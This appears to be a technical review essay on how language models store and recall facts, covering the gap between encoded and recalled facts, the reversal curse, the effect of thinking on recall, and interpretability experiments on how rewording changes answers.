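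Real tasks aren't independent, because a model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer another. The scoring rules therefore explain less of the real gap than this calculation suggests, but the published shares don't show how much less. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other grade thresholds, up to 0.99, and their main conclusions held. This doesn't settle how much the scoring rules contribute, since one success in two is easier than four in four at any threshold. It would be fairer to compare answers to the same single question with and without the article.

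The same problem affects the argument about rare facts. If the tasks were independent, encoding rates of 99.5 and 94.5 percent would correspond to success rates of about 93 and 77 percent on each task. The model would then recall 75 percent of the popular facts and 34 percent of the rare ones, a gap of about 40 points, nearly twice the observed gap. Rarity could therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall even if it made every task harder by the same amount.

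The 104 tests in which rewording had no significant effect compared the share of facts that a model got right under each wording, not whether it got the same facts right. A model could get 80 percent of facts right under each of two wordings but only 60 percent right under both. Faghih and colleagues found that individual answers do change with wording, and a single change can keep a fact from counting under the four-in-four rule.

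The article's text, which has a median length of 100 words, may also help a model guess because it can reveal a person's country, period and profession. The software that selected the facts had instructions to reject answers that the text gives away, such as South Africa after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Gemma 3 with one billion parameters encodes only 14 percent of the facts, so most of the answers are not obvious from the text. A stronger model could still make better guesses. To measure this, researchers could run the encoding tasks on articles about events after a model's training.

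Findings that compare scores under the same rule are the most secure. Models recall rare facts less often than popular ones, and they know more facts with thinking than without it. The difference between direct and reverse questions is also reliable, because each direction has two questions and the model must answer both. Looking only at encoded facts could favour direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tasks, but Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included all facts. Their claim that a quarter to a third of the facts are stored but inaccessible depends much more on how they defined those terms.

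### A cue of one token

A cue much shorter than an article can also recover answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model complete it. They used only answers with at least two tokens, since the cue would otherwise be the whole answer. Across 16 open models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

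The cue itself carries information, so a model might use it to narrow its guesses. The cue worked best when the model had already ranked that token highly, fixing about two thirds of errors when the token had been the second to fifth choice and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suggested the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones with more confidence, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer. But searching over possible first characters helped little without the answer key, because the models scored their own wrong beginnings higher than the correct ones.

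Multiple-choice questions give a model an even stronger cue. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), GPT-4o could almost never name a paper's authors if the paper had two citations or fewer, but it could often pick them from a list. The study attributes most such errors to retrieval rather than missing knowledge. But a model could choose correctly just by knowing who works on a topic, unless all the options come from the same field.

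*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) makes a similar argument about fine-tuning. After a model was trained on a specialist subject, its score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. Those tests cover other facts, so this is weak evidence that the model still stored the trivia answers it no longer gave.

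### The reversal curse

Reverse questions are hard because a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts, each worded 30 ways. One fact was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time.

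When the training text put the name before the description, the model later gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one in response to the description. A larger dataset, more varied wordings and other model sizes did not change this result. If the model had stored the reverse link and only had trouble recalling it, the correct name's probability should have been at least slightly higher. Models could easily reverse a fact when the prompt stated it.

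Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, as with Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given one of the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. GPT-5's gap on WikiProfile is much smaller, at nine points, perhaps because many Wikipedia facts also appear in the reverse order somewhere in the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment in which models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

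Calderon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". Their main evidence is that the difficulty disappears on multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. They infer that the models have stored the link in both directions.

A model might instead solve such a question by working forwards from the options. The reverse question about Paterson lists four bands, including Love and Money. A model that can recall the bassist of Love and Money can find the right option without any stored link from Paterson to the band. Results in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* fit this explanation. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on invented celebrities, then gave the models a description and asked for the name.

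| Order in training | Open question (word overlap with the right name) | Multiple choice with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

When the description came first in training, the models could produce the name unaided but did no better than chance when they had to choose it from a list. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, and the models usually began with one of the names. Starting from a name helps only if the model has learned to go from names to descriptions. Lin and colleagues still consider the reversal curse mainly a problem of backward recall. They take the scores of 65 to 78 percent as evidence that models understand the two orders as equivalent, but models could get those scores without having stored a reverse link.

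Training can improve a model's answers to reverse questions without linking the two directions of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words on either side of a fact. BERT-large then correctly answered 86 percent of reverse questions about invented celebrities, but none if training had never required it to predict the name. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and linear probes showed no consistent relationship between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although a more complex relationship is possible.

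If so, a failed reverse question can mean that the reverse entry is missing. WikiProfile can't detect this, because both of its encoding tasks ask for the object. A model that has stored only the direct order therefore counts as encoding the fact, and its failure on the reverse question counts as a recall failure. The missing entry need not be a permanent limitation. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a special mix of training data to raise a small model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 percent.

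### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps models answer questions such as where Oasis first played, which is surprising because these questions don't require several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right; it may let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it may help the model recall the answer itself. For models trained to think, more variety can't be the main reason, because they gave the correct answer more consistently with thinking. The larger Gemma models, which think only when a prompt tells them to, were more likely to give a correct answer at least once with thinking, but they were less consistent.

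They favor recall over inference as the explanation because thinking helps much more with encoded facts than with others. That evidence is suggestive at best. When a model fails even with the article's text, it probably has less relevant information overall and may lack the related facts that inference needs. The comparison group is also small, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts.

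In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined what the thinking text contributes by replacing it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length and having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer again. The table gives the share of single answers that were correct on two sets of 1,000 questions.

| Before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
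| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Thinking that states facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler made by repeating a meaningless sentence improved accuracy almost as much as ordinary thinking did. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter, not just the switch to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

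The content of the thinking matters more when the model gets up to 100 attempts per question and one correct answer is enough. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model stated while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with thinking turned off. This worked better than filler of the same length. For example, the model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but the right one when given a list of the first nine. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. Counting through a list of kings also looks a lot like inference, so this example doesn't clearly favor recall.

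A model's final answer is more often wrong when its thinking text contains a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71 percent of the time when every stated fact was correct and 32 percent when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

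The two papers are compatible, since additional computation and related facts could both help the model reach an answer it has stored. But thinking may also improve guesses. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to think about trivia questions by rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 60 to 70 percent on new TriviaQA questions, but only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent on the much harder SimpleQA. The trained model often stated the right answer earlier, without reasoning more deeply, and Ma and Hewitt note that it sometimes seemed simply to guess better.

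### Hidden knowledge as recall that depends on context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that these results may also explain hidden knowledge, where a probe finds a correct answer that the model doesn't give. The model may have encoded the fact in a way that only the right context brings out.

This is plausible, especially since *Inside-Out*, the 2025 study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, used only one wording per question. But WikiProfile doesn't measure hidden states, so it can't show that the two groups of facts are the same. An experimenter could check by taking the questions on which only the probe ranked the right answer first, and giving the same models the Wikipedia text that comes before each answer. If the models then answered correctly, the text alone might have been enough, so the experimenter would also have to test how often a model that had never seen the fact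 could answer from the same text.

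## What happens inside the model when the wording changes

Suppose a model names Microsoft when one prompt asks who developed DirectX, and Intel when another does. It may have stored the fact once, in a way that some wordings fail to reach. It may have stored separate traces for separate wordings, one of them wrong or weak. Or it may have stored no such fact, and name whichever company its training text most often put near "DirectX" or "is developed by". These accounts predict different results when an experimenter intervenes:

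| Intervention | One stored fact | Separate traces | Association only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the parameters that store the answer for one wording | Other wordings fail too | Other wordings still work | No stored fact to disable |
| Give a failing wording the hidden state of a working prompt about another fact | The right answer appears | The wrong answer remains | The wrong answer remains |
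| Change the subject or the relation | The answer changes | The answer changes | The answer often stays the same |

Faghih and colleagues suggest that rewording can make a model use a different retrieval path or activate a different association, but they didn't test which happens. Both could happen in the same model, for different facts.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by _". They blocked the last token from reading other tokens at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the answer, Apple, fell. Recall seems to take three steps:

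1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. The state for "Iron Man" comes to favor words such as "Marvel" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLPs removed about 88 percent of such related words.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent.
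3. In later layers, attention draws the answer from the subject's hidden state into the last token. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60 percent.

In the third step, attention extracts the answer from the subject's state, which takes more than copying. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the words that the state promoted. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in 68 percent of the prompts they gave GPT-2 XL.

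In a left-to-right model, a token's hidden state can't depend on later words. "DirectX is developed by _" and "DirectX is created by _" therefore give "DirectX" the same hidden states, and any difference between the answers must arise at later tokens. The model may still have stored the fact more than once, because later layers can store facts too. In about 30 percent of GPT-2 XL's extractions, the parameters of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) linked the subject to the answer.

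Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues later examined what appear to be the same GPT-2 XL prompts and attributed many of the correct answers to cues such as names. Some of what looks like recall may therefore be guessing.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the last step is less selective than this outline suggests. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it regardless of the question, so they raise the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of _". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many countries regardless of the subject. The correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it.

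This could explain how a small change of wording changes the answer. Suppose that in "The Colosseum is in the country of _", the subject adds 3 points to Rome and 2 to Italy, while the relation adds 2 each to Italy and Spain. Italy wins with 4. If a vaguer wording adds only half a point to each country, Italy drops to 2.5 and Rome wins with 3, even though the model's information about the Colosseum is the same.

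*Hallucination-R1* compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers at each layer. For one question with the answer "Greek", the model increasingly favored "Greek" in the later layers when given the original wording, but it came to favor "film" with one paraphrase and "English" with another. The paper presents this as a description of the failure, not proof of its cause.

The components involved in recalling facts also differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention layers mattered more. A DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but it is a version of a Qwen model, so it isn't independent evidence. Their methods also gave conflicting results for Qwen. Restoring the output of early attention layers after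 scrambling the subject greatly helped the model recover the fact, but cutting those layers out of a restored run did little harm. A third method, setting their output to zero, again indicated that attention mattered.

### A fact that only some wordings reach

With invented facts, experimenters know exactly which wordings a model was trained on. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M on 1,000 made-up countries and their capitals. One copy's training text gave them only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other's gave them in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B." Both copies then learned 1,000 new pairs, this time only as statements.

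| Prompt for a new pair | Trained on statements | Trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Neither copy had seen any new pair in the list form (the last row), so a separate trace for that wording can't explain the 97.7 percent. Associations with the prompt can't explain it either, because the right answer differs from country to country. The first stage must have taught the second copy how to retrieve facts it would learn later. Practice with currencies instead of capitals worked nearly as well, and even practice with wrong capitals helped a lot.

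In the copy trained on statements, Jang and colleagues then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the list prompt with the one from "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent, and the opposite swap lowered it from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A state from a prompt about a different country gave 95.1 percent, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6 percent. Those states don't contain the right capital, so the model must have drawn it from what it had stored about X.

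The last three figures come from an early layer, where much of the swap's effect amounts to replacing a colon with "is". Simply rewriting the list prompt to end in "is" gave 94.8 percent. Two layers later, a state from a prompt with no country in it recovered only 2 percent, while states from prompts about other facts still recovered 70 to 78 percent.

The end of the prompt mattered most. Across 16 wordings, accuracy rose from 2 to 97 percent as the number of final words shared with the training sentence rose from one to four. *User as Engram* (2026), which describes a method for writing facts about a user into a model as small local edits, reports a similar effect. After the researchers wrote each of four facts in one wording, the model correctly answered 10 of 20 rewordings, mainly those with the same ending. When they wrote the facts in every tested wording, it answered all 20. A model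 can therefore hold separate traces of a fact for different wordings, at least when they are deliberately written in.

These results come from small models and artificial facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60 percent with the list form after training on statements alone, probably because its earlier training included many lists. Jang and colleagues caution that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that their explanation doesn't cover every failure of recall.

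### Varied wording during training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography included details such as birth date, birth city, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text but correctly answered almost no questions about people in the test half. Larger models and longer training didn't help. When the training text included several versions of a biography, or shuffled its sentences, accuracy rose sharply.

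Probes suggested that the result depended on where the model stored a person's details. After training on several wordings of each biography, a nearly linear probe could read the details from the hidden states of the name, but after training on only one wording, the information was spread over the biography's other words. A model can learn to produce "Princeton" after sentences it has seen before without linking it to "Anya Briar Forger", and it then lacks the context it needs to answer a question that contains only the name.

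A fact that appears in only one fixed text is stored more like a separate trace tied to that context, while a fact that appears in many versions is stored more like a single entry under the person's name. If real training text works the same way, facts about famous people should be stored under their names more often than facts about obscure people.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also improved for the rest. Mixing questions about half the people into training from the start gave 86.6 percent accuracy on the other half, even when each person had only one biography. As with the invented capitals, models did well if their training included the form of the question before or while they learned the facts. Fine-tuning on questions afterwards did not have the same effect. BERT-like models failed even with varied text, unless the answer was a single word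 or several independent words.

### Whether each wording uses its own parameters

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for separate traces in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each wording in ParaRel, they identified "knowledge neurons", the MLP units that contribute most to the answer. For each fact, they then calculated the share of all the distinct neurons found that appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings gave the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}, one of the eight neurons would be shared, or 12.5 percent.

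With all three methods of finding neurons, 77 percent of facts in Llama 3 8B fell below the study's cutoff for neuron overlap between wordings. Different wordings of these facts shared about 3 percent of their neurons on average. The 77 percent depends on the cutoff, but even for facts above it, the wordings shared less than a fifth of their neurons.

Chen and colleagues next set the neurons to zero to erase the answers. The table shows the results for the facts below the cutoff in Llama 3 8B. In the first three numeric columns, 1 is the best possible score.

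| Neurons set to zero | Erased for the same wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those active across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The first row is what we would expect if each wording had its own trace. The third row is harder to reconcile with separate traces. Targeting neurons that are active across wordings erased the answer for other wordings almost as well as targeting the full set did, with far less damage, so the wordings must have something in common. The scores in the first column are also low, so the chosen neurons probably account for only part of each fact.

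A neuron's activity can also differ between wordings even if the neuron doesn't store the fact. For example, a neuron that responds to the phrase "is developed by" would be active only for that wording, even if the model had stored the fact only once. Chen and colleagues found that attention helps select the neurons. When they weakened the attention a prompt relied on, the neurons for that prompt became less active, while those for other wordings hardly changed. This result is consistent with different wordings reaching the same stored copy of the fact by different routes, as well as with the model storing separate copies for different wordings.

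*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the connections that models use when they rate sentences on a scale, and found much more overlap. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap after rewording the instruction was 74.9 percent, at least as high as the 65 to 70 percent between two halves of the same data. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because rating sentences doesn't require recalling a particular fact, but it shows that changing the wording doesn't always lead to low overlap.

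### What co-occurrence can explain

The 2022 study by Elazar and colleagues, which estimated how BERT's training text influences its answers, distinguishes three shortcuts. A model that has memorized an exact sentence will tend to fail on a paraphrase. A model that picks the object most often found with a particular wording will give the same answer for different subjects. A model that picks the object most often found with a subject will give the same answer for different relations, so if "Barack Obama" appears most often with "Chicago", it will give Chicago as his birthplace.

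Only the first two shortcuts explain why rewording changes an answer. The third does not depend on the wording, so it should make answers more consistent, including wrong ones, and a consistency test would not reveal that a model relies on it.

To estimate the effect of each shortcut, Elazar and colleagues adjusted for other influences $Z$:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Here $X$ is the statistic under study, such as which object appears most often with a wording, and $Y$ is whether the model predicts that object. The formula compares cases with the same $Z$, then averages over all values of $Z$, weighting each by how common it is. Significant effects appeared in the 32 models tested.

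Making a good guess from association is reasonable when a model has never seen the fact. Here the facts came from Wikipedia, which was part of the training text, so the models had the chance to learn them. Even so, an average effect doesn't show which individual answers came from a shortcut.

### Comparing hidden states across wordings

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether correct answers last longer when the hidden states behind them are stable. Their test, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems). Each item has an original question and versions that paraphrase it or change its format, context or language, making 76,766 queries in total. They ran the test on 16 models.

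For each query, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Switching to French, say, moves the states for all items in much the same way, so they estimated this common shift from other items and removed it. It accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the squared movement. The stability score depends on what remains:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{1+D}.$$

$D$ is the remaining distance between an item's state in the changed version and in the original, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. It is the median over the kinds of change, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. If changing the question moves the state for one person's native language by the typical distance between two people's states, $D$ is 1 and the score is 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on facts was 0.407, a $D$ of about 1.5.

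Shi and colleagues took the items that a model answered correctly in the original version, used some kinds of change to calculate each item's stability, and measured accuracy on a kind of change they had left out. Qwen2.5-7B was 83.8 percent accurate on high-stability items and 66.3 percent accurate on low-stability ones.

Stability did not rise steadily with size:

| Family | Average stability, smallest model to largest |
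|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | 0.475, 0.516, 0.545, 0.480 |
| OLMo-2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion) | 0.431, 0.542, 0.606, 0.532 |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) | 0.585, 0.677, 0.650, 0.684 |
| Llama 3 (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion) | 0.538, 0.617, 0.646, 0.666 |

However, the ranking of models depends heavily on dividing by the typical distance. Without this step, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the original.

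The 17.5-point gap is also less useful for predicting failures than its size suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor based on the model's output had an AUROC of 0.715. Adding the stability score raised this to 0.717, and then adding a score for how well items of one kind keep their arrangement relative to each other raised it to 0.733.

The correlation also doesn't show that unstable states cause the errors. An obscure fact may have both an unstable state and a fragile answer because the model rarely saw it. A stable state can also support a wrong answer, since the score doesn't measure correctness. Under all three accounts, an item's state can move when its wording changes.

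Shi and colleagues did carry out one intervention. They replaced the last token's state in a changed query with the state from the original question, either for the same item or for a different item of the same kind:

| Depth in the model | Answers recovered, same item | Answers recovered, different item |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

Halfway through the model, a state from another item worked about as well as one from the same item, much as with the invented capitals. A state at that depth seems to help the model find the answer without containing it. In the last quarter, the state probably already contains the answer, so inserting it nearly supplies that answer. The 87 percent is therefore weak evidence about how the model stored the fact.

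### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A useful experiment would start with facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. The first check, which needs only prompts, is whether the model gives the same answer when the successful wording is used with an invented subject or changed to ask about a different relation. If it does, association is the most likely explanation for the correct answer.

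For the remaining facts, the experimenter could replace hidden states in the failing prompt with hidden states from working prompts about other facts. Those other facts should have different answers, and the experimenter should make the swap before the answer reaches the last token. If the model then gives the right answer, it had probably stored the fact but could not retrieve it with the original wording.

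Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, offer a way to do this without choosing a single donor. They changed the instruction given with a text, for example from asking about its topic to asking about its emotion, and fitted a map from the hidden states under one instruction to those under the other. They then applied the map to new texts and checked whether the model behaved as if it had received the second instruction. A shift, rotation and rescaling shared across texts explained much of the change, but a map that could also mix dimensions came closer to the full effect.

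For facts, the map would run from the failing wording to the successful one, and the data used to fit it would have to exclude the test facts. A simple map is safer because a powerful one, like a powerful probe, could learn likely answers from the subjects' names.

The last test changes the parameters. The experimenter could disable the units that matter for one wording and then ask the question in the other wordings, disabling a random set of the same size as a control. The experimenter would first have to exclude units that respond to the wording itself, by checking which ones are also active for other subjects. If the model still answers the other wordings correctly, that favors separate traces of the fact for different wordings, but only if the erasure fully succeeded on the first wording, which it rarely did in the experiments on Llama 3 8B.
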